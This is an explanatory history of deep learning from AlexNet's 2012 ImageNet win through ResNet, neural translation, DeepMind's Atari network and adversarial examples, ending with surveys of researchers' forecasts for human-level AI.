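AlexNet has about 61 million weights in total. Each filter in the first layer has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, so the layer's 96 filters have 34,848. The layer needs so few because each filter uses the same weights at all 3,025 positions. If each of the layer's 290,400 units had its own weight for every input number, the layer would need about 44 billion. The first fully connected layer doesn't share weights. It receives 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers from the last pooling step, and each of its 4,096 units has a separate weight for each number. That makes almost 38 million weights, more than a thousand times as many as in the first convolutional layer.

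The convolutional layers have less than 4% of the weights but do about nine-tenths of the multiplications, because the network uses each of their weights many times per image. This is why a fast GPU program for convolution mattered so much.

The last layer gives one score for each category, z₁ to z₁₀₀₀. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z₁₀₀₀))

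The exponentials make every value positive, and dividing by their sum makes the values add up to 1. For example, with three categories and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For the contest, the program listed the five categories with the highest probabilities.

### How the network learned

Training used the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct category:

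L = −ln p(correct)

The loss is zero if the network is certain and right, and grows without limit as the probability of the correct category approaches zero. A network that gives all 1,000 categories the same probability has a loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Combining softmax with cross-entropy makes the gradient for each score simple: it is the category's probability, minus 1 if the category is the correct one. If the second of the three categories in the example is correct, the gradients are 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09, so training raises the second score and lowers the others, mostly the first. Backpropagation carries these gradients back through all eight layers.

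The program computed the average gradient over batches of 128 images and updated every weight w in two steps:

v ← 0.9v − 0.0005εw − εg

w ← w + v

In this formula, g is the average gradient and ε is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The variable v, called momentum, keeps nine-tenths of the previous change. If the gradient points the same way for many batches, v builds up until the steps are ten times as large as they would be without momentum. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the changes largely cancel. The middle term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Researchers normally use it to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely, but Krizhevsky and colleagues found that it also reduced AlexNet's error on the training data.

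The learning rate started at 0.01. Krizhevsky divided it by ten whenever the error on the validation images stopped falling, which happened three times. Training took five to six days and went through the full set of training images about 90 times, with nearly 900,000 updates to the network's weights.

With so many weights, the network could easily have memorised its training images instead of learning what the categories look like, a problem called overfitting. One label out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels carry about 12 million bits, far too few to determine 60 million weights. The team used two main methods to reduce overfitting.

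The first was data augmentation, or making altered copies of the training images. The program cut a random 224-pixel patch out of each 256-pixel image and mirrored half of the patches, which gave 2,048 versions of every photograph. It also shifted the colours slightly to imitate changes in lighting. The computer's ordinary processor prepared these versions while the GPUs trained on the previous batch, so this added no training time. Without the random patches, the team would have had to use a much smaller network.

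The second remedy, dropout, was a recent idea from Hinton's group. For each training image, the program switched off each unit in the first two fully connected layers, which held most of the weights, with a probability of one half. A switched-off unit output zero, and its weights did not change on that image. Since any of the other units might be off, each unit had to learn something useful in many different combinations. In effect, every image trained a different network, and all these networks shared their weights. At test time the program used all the units, so about twice as many were active, and it halved their outputs to compensate. This roughly averaged the predictions of all the smaller networks. Dropout about doubled the number of updates that training needed.

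The network was also too big for one graphics card. Krizhevsky used two Nvidia GTX 580 cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each, and put half of the filters in each layer on each card. Copying data between the cards takes time, so the filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers read only the maps on their own card. This is why a second-layer filter in the table is 48 maps deep although the first layer produces 96. The third layer and the fully connected layers read from both cards. Because of the split, the first-layer filters on one card became almost completely insensitive to colour in every run, while those on the other specialised in it.

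### The results

The error of 15.3% that is usually quoted for AlexNet is the average prediction of seven networks, two of which had learned from additional images. Krizhevsky and colleagues give the figures separately:

| Entry in the 2012 contest | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- |
| One network | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks | 16.4% |
| One larger network, first trained on all of ImageNet | 16.6% |
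| Average of seven networks (the five, and two first trained on all of ImageNet) | 15.3% |
| Runner-up, University of Tokyo | 26.2% |

The last two networks had an extra convolutional layer and were first trained to sort 15 million ImageNet photographs into 22,000 categories. The official results list the 15.3% as using extra training data. The fairest figure to compare with the runner-up's is therefore 16.4%, which the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives for AlexNet. The choice of figure makes little difference to the outcome, because even a single network trained only on the supplied images was eight percentage points ahead of the runner-up, which combined several classifiers.

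AlexNet also won the second task, in which programs had to name the object and draw a box around it. Its error rate was 33.5%, compared with 50.0% for Oxford's entry. The Toronto team did not enter the third task, which was to identify a dog's breed given the dog's position in the image. The Tokyo group won that task.

Krizhevsky and colleagues used the 2010 version of the contest for most of their experiments because the organisers had released its test labels. A single network had a top-5 error of 17.0% and a top-1 error of 37.5%, compared with the previous best published figures of 25.7% and 45.7%. The conference's website still displays an older abstract with errors of 18.9% and 39.7%, apparently from before the last rounds of tuning.

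On a bigger version of ImageNet, with 10,184 categories, AlexNet with one extra layer classified 32.6% of images correctly on its first guess. Google's much larger network from that June had reached 19.2% on a version of about the same size.

The paper also reports how much some parts of the design contributed. Using two cards instead of one, with twice as many filters in most convolutional layers, lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points, as did the normalisation step. Overlapping the pooling squares lowered it by 0.3 points, and averaging predictions over ten patches of each photograph at test time lowered it by another 1.3. These add up to 4 points, less than half of AlexNet's lead over the best earlier method on the 2010 images. The rest must have come from training a large convolutional network for a long time on over a million images, with ReLUs to make this fast enough and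 dropout and augmentation to keep the network from memorising the training images.

Depth mattered too, since removing any one of the middle layers raised the top-1 error by about 2 points. Each convolutional layer had only about 1% of the weights, so the loss of weights can hardly explain the increase. The paper gives few details of the test, and a shallower network might have recovered some of the difference if it had been tuned separately. But the result agrees with speech researchers' finding that spreading the same number of weights over more layers helped.

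### What the result showed

The organisers announced the results at a workshop in Florence in October 2012. Li had planned to stay at home with her baby but flew over when she saw the results. According to Understanding AI, Krizhevsky spoke to a packed room, and LeCun stood up afterwards and called the network "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Hsu writes that veteran vision researchers were not convinced. The organisers' slides from that day, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012), were fairly restrained. They put the Toronto team's talk last that afternoon and listed convolutional networks as the year's promising technique, just as they listed Fisher vectors for 2011. The organisers then asked whether to hold the contest again in 2013.

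LeCun had reason to feel vindicated. In the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by his group because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers assumed that a good system needed careful design based on an understanding of the task. The 2012 result was strong evidence against this because the test images were secret, the margin was far larger than the differences between the other leading teams, and those teams were experts at the method they used. Hardware alone does not easily explain the result, since the runner-up also used a lot of computing.

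The learned features were also better at matching images by the objects in them, as researchers had wanted designed features to do. For a given photograph, the team looked up the training images that produced the most similar outputs in the last hidden layer. For a dog or an elephant, these were mostly other dogs or elephants in quite different poses, although their pixels had little in common.

AlexNet's designers built some knowledge into it rather than leaving it to learn everything from data. A convolutional network is designed on the assumption that nearby pixels are related and that a useful pattern may appear anywhere in the picture. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they needed this built-in knowledge because even ImageNet was too small for a network to learn everything from it. They also trained AlexNet on mirrored copies of the images with the same labels, since a mirrored dog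 is still a dog. Researchers still had to design the network and its training, but this took less knowledge of each particular task than designing features by hand.

The second conclusion was that greater scale would bring better results. In the paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets to be enough to improve their results, and one of the slides they showed in Florence reads "More data = good". Later contest winners soon showed that this was right, but the evidence in 2012 was thin, and Sutskever's confidence in scale went well beyond it. The evidence consisted of the comparison between one GPU and two, and the network first trained on all of ImageNet, where an extra layer and about twelve times as many photographs lowered the error from 18.2% to 16.6%. That gain was real but modest, and the paper contained no measurements of how error falls as networks grow.

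The paper does not discuss general intelligence, and the result was only weak evidence about it. AlexNet could only label a photograph with one of 1,000 fixed names, after seeing about 1,200 labelled examples of each. It had no memory of earlier images, could not use language beyond its list of labels, and took no actions. Even at this task, its first guess was wrong more than a third of the time. Everyday objects such as ladles could be very hard to recognise. Averaged over all the entries in the contest, the top-5 error was 88% for ladles, compared with 0.2% for geysers. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought their networks were still many orders of magnitude short of matching the part of the human visual system that recognises objects.

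The best argument that AlexNet mattered beyond image recognition was that, within about a year, networks trained with backpropagation on GPUs had beaten the established systems for both speech and images. Hsu suggests that this second success pointed to deep learning as a possible general-purpose approach to AI. That was a reasonable guess about the learning method, but each trained network could still do only the task it was trained for. Training in both fields also required a correct answer for every example, supplied either by people or by a system they had built. Many abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as planning or holding a conversation, had no dataset comparable to ImageNet in 2012.

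## From images to translation and games, 2013 to 2015

At the end of 2012, a sceptic could still regard deep learning's successes with speech and images as two special cases. AI researchers thought they had seen a special case before in TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon in the early 1990s by playing against itself and became better than the best human players. Others tried its method on chess, Go and checkers with less success. According to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), this led to a widespread belief that the method only worked for backgammon, perhaps because the dice made the program try many different positions.

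Between 2013 and 2015, deep learning spread to translation and video games, tasks very different from labelling photographs. For anyone trying to guess how far AI was from human level, this mattered more than any single score. Success in a new field made it more likely that the learning method would also work on problems nobody had tried yet, while a lower error on ImageNet was evidence about image recognition. Researchers picked problems with plenty of data and a clear measure of success, so the evidence was weaker than a list of successes suggests. Still, they could not have produced such a list ten years earlier, even by choosing problems just as carefully.

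### Deeper networks on ImageNet

Most of the ImageNet contest's entrants switched to AlexNet's approach within a year. Russakovsky and colleagues counted 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. Nine teams beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%, including Andrew Howard, a consultant who entered alone. Oxford's group had used Fisher vectors in 2012. In 2014 it came second with an error rate of 7.3%, using convolutional networks of up to 19 layers.

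| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | AlexNet (Toronto) | 16.4% | A large convolutional network trained on GPUs |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Several networks averaged, with a design based on pictures of what the units responded to |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | A deeper and wider network, with extra layers that kept the amount of calculation down |
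| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.57% | Up to 152 layers, with residual connections |

The images and categories stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, and these winners trained only on the supplied photographs, so the error rate fell from 16.4% to 6.7% because of better networks, not more data.

But adding layers did not always help. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained two ordinary convolutional networks on ImageNet, one with 18 layers and one with 34. The deeper network had a slightly higher top-1 error, 28.5% compared with 27.9%. It also made more errors on the training images, so overfitting could not be the reason.

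This was odd, because a 34-layer network can in principle always match an 18-layer one. It could copy the 18 layers and use the other 16 to pass their input on unchanged. Good settings of the weights therefore existed, but gradient descent did not find them. He and colleagues checked that the gradients were not vanishing, and training for three times as long did not solve the problem either. They left the cause for later work but found a simple way round it. Every two or three layers, they added a shortcut that carries the input past those layers and adds it to their output:

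y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input and F(x) is what the layers compute from it. The layers only have to learn the residual, the difference between their input and the best output. If the best output is the input unchanged, training only has to push the weights towards zero, which is easier than learning to reproduce the input through several nonlinear layers. The shortcut has no weights and takes almost no calculation.

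With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell from 28.5% to 25.0%, and networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers did better. The 152-layer network needed 11.3 billion multiplications per image, compared with 19.6 billion for Oxford's 19-layer network. An average of six networks won the contest with an error of 3.57%. The learned features also helped with locating objects in images. When the team replaced Oxford's network with a 101-layer residual network in a program for that task, the program's score on a standard test rose by 28%.

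Adding layers still did not always improve accuracy. A network with 1,202 layers trained without difficulty on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, but its test error was 7.9%, compared with 6.4% for a network with 110 layers. Kaiming He and his colleagues attributed the higher error to overfitting.

### The human score

The usual figure for human error on ImageNet, 5.1%, comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford and later one of OpenAI's first researchers. Karpathy, who says people jokingly call him the "reference human" for ImageNet, had to learn a lot about dog breeds for the task.

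In the test described by Russakovsky and colleagues, the labeller saw a photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example images, and chose five categories. After practising on 500 images, he labelled 1,500 from the test set at about one a minute, although some animals took several minutes. His error rate was 5.1%, and GoogLeNet's on the same images was 6.8%. A second person practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%. Nearly half of the second person's mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list.

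So GoogLeNet was already better than one of the two people in 2014. In February 2015, the Microsoft group reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, the first published result below the human figure of 5.1%. This lead means very little, because the human figure came from a sample of 1,500 images and could easily be off by half a percentage point in either direction by chance. The 3.57% error reported that December is stronger evidence that a network had beaten this one labeller. But two careful people working together would probably have done better than either alone. On the 204 images that both people labelled, both were wrong on only 2.4%, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%.

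The first labeller and GoogLeNet also made very different kinds of mistakes. More than a third of the labeller's errors were confusions between similar animals, such as breeds of dog, and about a quarter came from not thinking of the correct category. These errors mostly reflect gaps in knowledge and practice. GoogLeNet was good at dog breeds, but about a fifth of its errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, which caused the labeller no errors. It also had trouble with colour filters, drawings, toys and statues.

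The Microsoft researchers cautioned that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general. The contest did not test, for example, whether a program could tell what was happening in a scene. The winning error fell to 2.25% by 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision*.

### Translation with two networks

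A network like AlexNet has inputs and outputs of fixed size. But sentences vary in length, and a translation may have more or fewer words than the original, in a different order. The standard translation systems of the time dealt with this by splitting a sentence into short phrases, looking up likely translations of each in a huge table, and searching for the best combination and order with the help of a language model.

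Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, replaced all of this with two networks trained together at Google. Both were four-layer long short-term memory networks. The first, the encoder, reads the English sentence one word at a time and updates its internal state after each word. After the last word, this state is a list of 8,000 numbers, whether the sentence has three words or fifty.

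The decoder starts from this list, v, and gives a probability to each of 80,000 French words as the first word of the translation. The program chooses a word and feeds it back into the decoder, which then gives probabilities for the next word, and so on until the decoder produces a marker for the end of the sentence. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these steps:

p(y₁, …, y_T | v) = p(y₁ | v) × p(y₂ | v, y₁) × … × p(y_T | v, y₁, …, y_(T−1))

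Suppose the decoder gives "le" a probability of 0.5, then "chat" 0.4, "dort" 0.5 and the end marker 0.8. The translation "le chat dort" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08. The most likely first word can lead to a poor sentence, so the program kept up to 12 partial translations at each step and extended all of them.

Training raised the log of this probability for human translations, which amounts to applying AlexNet's cross-entropy loss to each word. The networks had 384 million weights, and training on 12 million pairs of sentences took about ten days on eight GPUs. Feeding in the English words in reverse order helped a lot because it put the first English words close to the first French ones, so the network had some short connections to learn first by backpropagation.

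The team measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that counts how many short runs of words a translation shares with one by a human translator:

| System for English to French | BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| One pair of networks, English in normal order | 26.2 |
| One pair of networks, English reversed | 30.6 |
| Older phrase-based system | 33.3 |
| Five pairs of networks combined | 34.8 |
| Older system, with the five pairs helping to choose among its 1,000 best candidates | 36.5 |
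| Best system of 2014 | 37.0 |

A single pair of networks scored lower than the older system, and even five pairs together scored lower than the best system. But the networks had no phrase table, no grammar and no separate language model, and they could not output words outside their vocabulary. They were also a first attempt, while researchers had been improving phrase-based systems for years. It was reasonable to expect that a little more work would put the networks ahead.

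Sutskever and colleagues thought their method would probably also do well on other problems in which both input and output are sequences, such as answering questions, because nothing in it was specific to translation. In their introduction, they went further and claimed that if some setting of a large network's weights does a task well, and there is enough labelled data, then "supervised backpropagation will find these parameters and solve the problem". They thought such a setting was likely to exist for tasks that people can do very quickly. On this view, a network could learn any quick human judgement from enough labelled examples. This was mostly a conjecture in 2014, and He and colleagues soon showed that backpropagation did not always work this way. A better setting of the weights existed for their plain 34-layer network, but backpropagation did not find it. The conjecture was still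 a very good guide to which research to attempt next.

A few months earlier, Kyunghyun Cho, Yoshua Bengio and others had presented a similar encoder and decoder in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), which they used mainly to improve a phrase-based system. Turning a long sentence into one list of numbers of fixed length seemed likely to lose information, so Cho and Bengio, working with Dzmitry Bahdanau, soon let the decoder refer back to individual words of the original, a method called attention. Their system scored only 28.5 on the same test, but later language models depended on attention.

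### Learning Atari games from the screen

Training a network to translate still required a correct answer for every example. In reinforcement learning, a program instead learns by trial and error from rewards, without being told which action was right. Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind used this method to train a convolutional network to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. They presented the work at a workshop in December 2013, shortly before Google bought DeepMind. The program was close to the game-playing machine that Legg had described in 2011.

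The network's input was the last four screens, converted to greyscale and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. The images were square because the team used Krizhevsky's GPU code, which only accepted square images. The network had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer, and one output for each joystick action, with between 4 and 18 actions depending on the game. It had fewer than 700,000 weights, about a hundredth as many as AlexNet.

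Each output estimates an action's value, Q(s, a). This is the total future reward the program can expect if it takes action a when the screens show s, and plays as well as possible from then on. Rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor γ per step. If the program knew these values exactly, it could play perfectly by always taking the action with the highest one. It does not know them, so it learns from a target that it computes partly from its own estimates:

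y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here, r is the reward the program has just received, s′ is what the screens show next, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. If the game has ended, the target is just r. Training reduces the squared difference (y − Q(s, a))².

Suppose γ is 0.9, the program has just earned 1 point by hitting a brick, and the network's estimate for the best next action is 5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the network's estimate for the action just taken was 5, training moves it slightly toward 5.5. The target is mostly a guess, but it includes one real reward, so on average it is slightly better than the old estimate. During training, the estimates rise first for screens just before a score, then for the screens that lead to them.

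Earlier researchers had found that using neural networks for this kind of learning could make the estimates diverge instead of settling down. Successive screens are nearly identical, so a batch of them contains little information. The program's behaviour also determines what data it learns from. If it currently tends to move left, it will learn mostly about the left side of the screen. Mnih and colleagues dealt with both problems through experience replay. The program stored its last million steps and trained on random batches of 32 of them, which mixed old and new behaviour and let it use each step many times. To explore, it acted at random all of the time at first and a tenth of the time after the first million frames.

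The team tried seven games with the same design and settings, except that the program normally skipped three of every four frames, which made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible, so there it skipped two of every three. The last column below sets random play at 0% and an expert human player at 100%:

| Game | Best earlier learning program | DeepMind's network | Human expert | Network relative to human |
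| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The network beat the human on three games. (The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives six, which does not match these scores.) The earlier programs in the table used features that people had designed for Atari games, as did an evolutionary method that did better than the network on Space Invaders.

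In February 2015, DeepMind published results for 49 games in *Nature*. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report that an improved version of the network beat earlier learning programs on 43 of them. DeepMind set the threshold for human-level play at 75% of a professional games tester's score, measured as in the table, and the network passed it on 29 games. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would knock out bricks from behind. The network did much worse without experience replay. In *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2015) found it especially impressive that the program had no background knowledge of bats, balls or lasers.

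The learning method was general, but DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so a network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong. The networks also tended to do poorly at games that require long-term strategies, and Mnih and colleagues gave Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders as examples. A network's input covered only about a fifth of a second of play, and it had no other memory.

Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye were harder still because their rewards are rare and random exploration seldom finds them, as Hosu and Rebedea explain in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016). If reaching the first reward took ten particular moves in a row, each chosen from 18 options, random play would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts, and until then the program would have nothing to learn from. Hosu and Rebedea got better results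 by starting the program from points that human players had already reached, but this meant it no longer learned entirely without human help. In 2015 nobody knew how to get deep networks to plan far ahead. By 2020, according to *Learning to Play*, a program could play all 57 games of a larger set well.

### Labelled data and adversarial examples

Translation and games avoided the hand labelling that ImageNet had needed, but only because training data or feedback was readily available. Translators at institutions such as the European Parliament and the United Nations had already produced matching French and English texts for other reasons. An Atari game calculates the score automatically, and a program can lose thousands of times without doing any harm. Few everyday tasks have either advantage, so it was hard to tell how well deep learning would work on other kinds of problems.

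The other known weakness was that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel a photograph. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described this discovery in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The group included Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, another future co-founder of OpenAI. They looked for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a network give a wrong answer of their choice, and found one for every image they tried. AlexNet labelled a varied set of the altered photographs as ostriches. The average change was less than two of a pixel's 256 levels of brightness. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples.

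Small changes chosen to mislead a network caused far more errors than much stronger random noise. A network got none of the handwritten digits in MNIST right after such changes, but it still got half of them right with so much random noise that people could hardly read them. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the weakness was not an accident of one training run.

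Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. A unit's sum changes by the total of each input's change times its weight. If an attacker moves every input by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction of the weight's sign, all of these contributions add up instead of cancelling:

change in the sum = ε × m × n

Here m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. For an image of AlexNet's input size, n is 150,528. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, the sum changes by about 10.5. If the sum is a category's score in a softmax, this change multiplies the category's odds by more than 30,000. Units such as the ReLU make deep networks behave almost linearly over small distances, which also makes them easy to train. An attacker can find which way to change each pixel by using backpropagation to compute the gradient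 with respect to the image instead of the weights.

Training on adversarial examples lowered a network's error on them from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST, but the network was still highly confident when it was wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts behind the labels, and had "built a Potemkin village" that worked only on naturally occurring images. That may be too harsh, since the networks' features also worked well for locating objects, a task they had not been trained on. But the errors on adversarial examples were a good reason not to take a low ImageNet error as evidence that a network recognized images the way a person does. At the end of 2014, no network could resist such attacks and still match the best accuracy on ordinary images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026)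 shows that researchers were still trying to explain the weakness more than a decade later.

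## What researchers forecast before and after 2012

AlexNet probably did not convince AI researchers as a group that human-level AI was near, although people often say it changed expectations in this way. In surveys, researchers' typical date for human-level AI was no earlier in 2016 than in 2011, and it moved much closer only after 2022. Some researchers expected human-level AI sooner than most of their colleagues, but the best known of them, Shane Legg, had settled on his date before AlexNet existed.

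### Polls before AlexNet and in the months after it

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. Most thought it would take 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) collects several later polls. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 41% of 123 participants thought machines would need more than another 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. People at meetings about artificial general intelligence (AGI) were more optimistic. In 2009, 21 participants at an AGI conference estimated when there would be an even chance that a machine could pass for a person in conversation, and their median answer was 2040. In 2011,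 35 people at a similar meeting gave 2050 for human-level machine intelligence.

Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, then ran a larger survey of their own. They thought the phrase "human-level intelligence" was vague and put people off, so they asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming science continued without major disruption. They could pick any year up to 5000, or "never".

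| Group | Asked in | Replies | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences | December 2012 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | April 2013 | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | May 2013 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
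| All | | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

These are medians, so half of the respondents in each group gave an earlier year and half a later one. They leave out the people who answered "never", about 4% of respondents for the 50% question and 16.5% for the 90% question.

The first questionnaires went out the month after the ImageNet workshop in Florence, so the survey didn't measure opinion before AlexNet. The answers show that AlexNet made little immediate impression on respondents. When asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science and 40% chose neural networks, which came fourth. Faster hardware got 37% and large datasets 36%. People at AGI conferences also gave about the same date as in 2009, although the 2009 question was different.

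Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey were leading AI researchers, while the largest group had attended a conference on building AGI and could be expected to think it feasible. That group was also the most likely to reply, and its answers pulled the overall median down to 2040. The medians for the other three groups were 2048 or 2050. The survey was still influential. In August 2015, GiveWell's overview for donors, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), cited recent surveys in which many AI researchers saw a substantial probability of HLMI in 10 to 40 years. That summary was fair, but few of the respondents trained neural networks professionally.

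### The 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They invited everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, the field's two main meetings, and 352 of the 1,634 people they contacted (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, which should have reduced self-selection by people with strong views about AGI.

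They also redefined HLMI to mean that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that could do most jobs as well as an average worker would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but fall far short of this one.

The result people usually quote is a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. To get these figures, Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, giving a probability for every future year, and then averaged the curves rather than taking a median. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the average is 40%, but the median is 20%. AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, published the plain medians in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Among respondents who got the question in Müller and Bostrom's form, the median answers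 were 15, 40 and 100 years.

| Survey | Definition of HLMI | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, all | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most cited authors | Same | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016, plain medians | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2031 | 2056 | 2116 |
| Walsh, 2017, 200 AI researchers | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
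| Walsh, 2017, 101 robotics researchers | Same | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |

So the median for an even chance moved about 16 years later while deep learning was succeeding at one task after another. AI Impacts called this surprising, but less so given the stricter definition. Walsh's survey suggests that the definition was not the main reason. He used Müller and Bostrom's wording with authors from mainstream AI conferences and still got 2061. His non-experts, readers of a news article about a poker program, gave 2039, almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's respondents.

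I don't think the data are good enough to conclude that mainstream researchers had always expected HLMI around 2060 and that Müller and Bostrom had simply asked the wrong people. The only mainstream technical groups in the earlier survey had 29 and 26 replies. Walsh's respondents were also asked about HLMI after sorting 70 occupations by whether machines would take them over, which may have affected their answers. In the 2016 survey, people who had to think about particular occupations first, and then about all of them, put full automation of labour 90 years away, compared with 40 years for HLMI. Taken literally, these forecasts are inconsistent, since machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every job.

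Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. The median answer to "in what year will the chance be 50%?" was 40 years away, but the median answer to "what is the chance in 40 years?" was 30%. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Differences this large could easily hide a real shift of five or ten years in expectations between 2012 and 2016, but a dramatic shift should have left some trace, and there is none.

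Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, but they apparently did not infer that HLMI was close. Walsh describes a March 2016 poll of Fellows of the main American AI association that had a similar result. Of the 80 who replied, including Hinton and Brooks, none expected superintelligence within 10 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. However, superintelligence is a higher bar than HLMI, and the poll offered only four answers.

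### When the dates came closer

Forecasts hardly changed for another six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey from late 2019 in which machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. A small group of them had also answered a survey in 2016, and their date moved from 2062 to 2076, though this could easily be chance.

The change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when the forecast date moved 13 years earlier, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The newest survey round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports its forecast dates.

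| Survey taken | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Years away | Even chance of full automation of labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that anyone could talk to, in November 2022, between the second and third rounds. The average forecast had moved very little during ten years of falling error rates, but it moved by more than a decade after ChatGPT and its successors appeared. The surveys cannot prove that ChatGPT caused the change, but nothing else in the period explains it nearly as well.

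More recent polls disagree widely. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and experienced forecasters gave a median of 2050 for AGI. Its demanding definition required AI to outdo the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. In October, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said such a system already existed and another 24% expected one within two years. The sample was small, but the two polls differ mostly because they define AGI differently.

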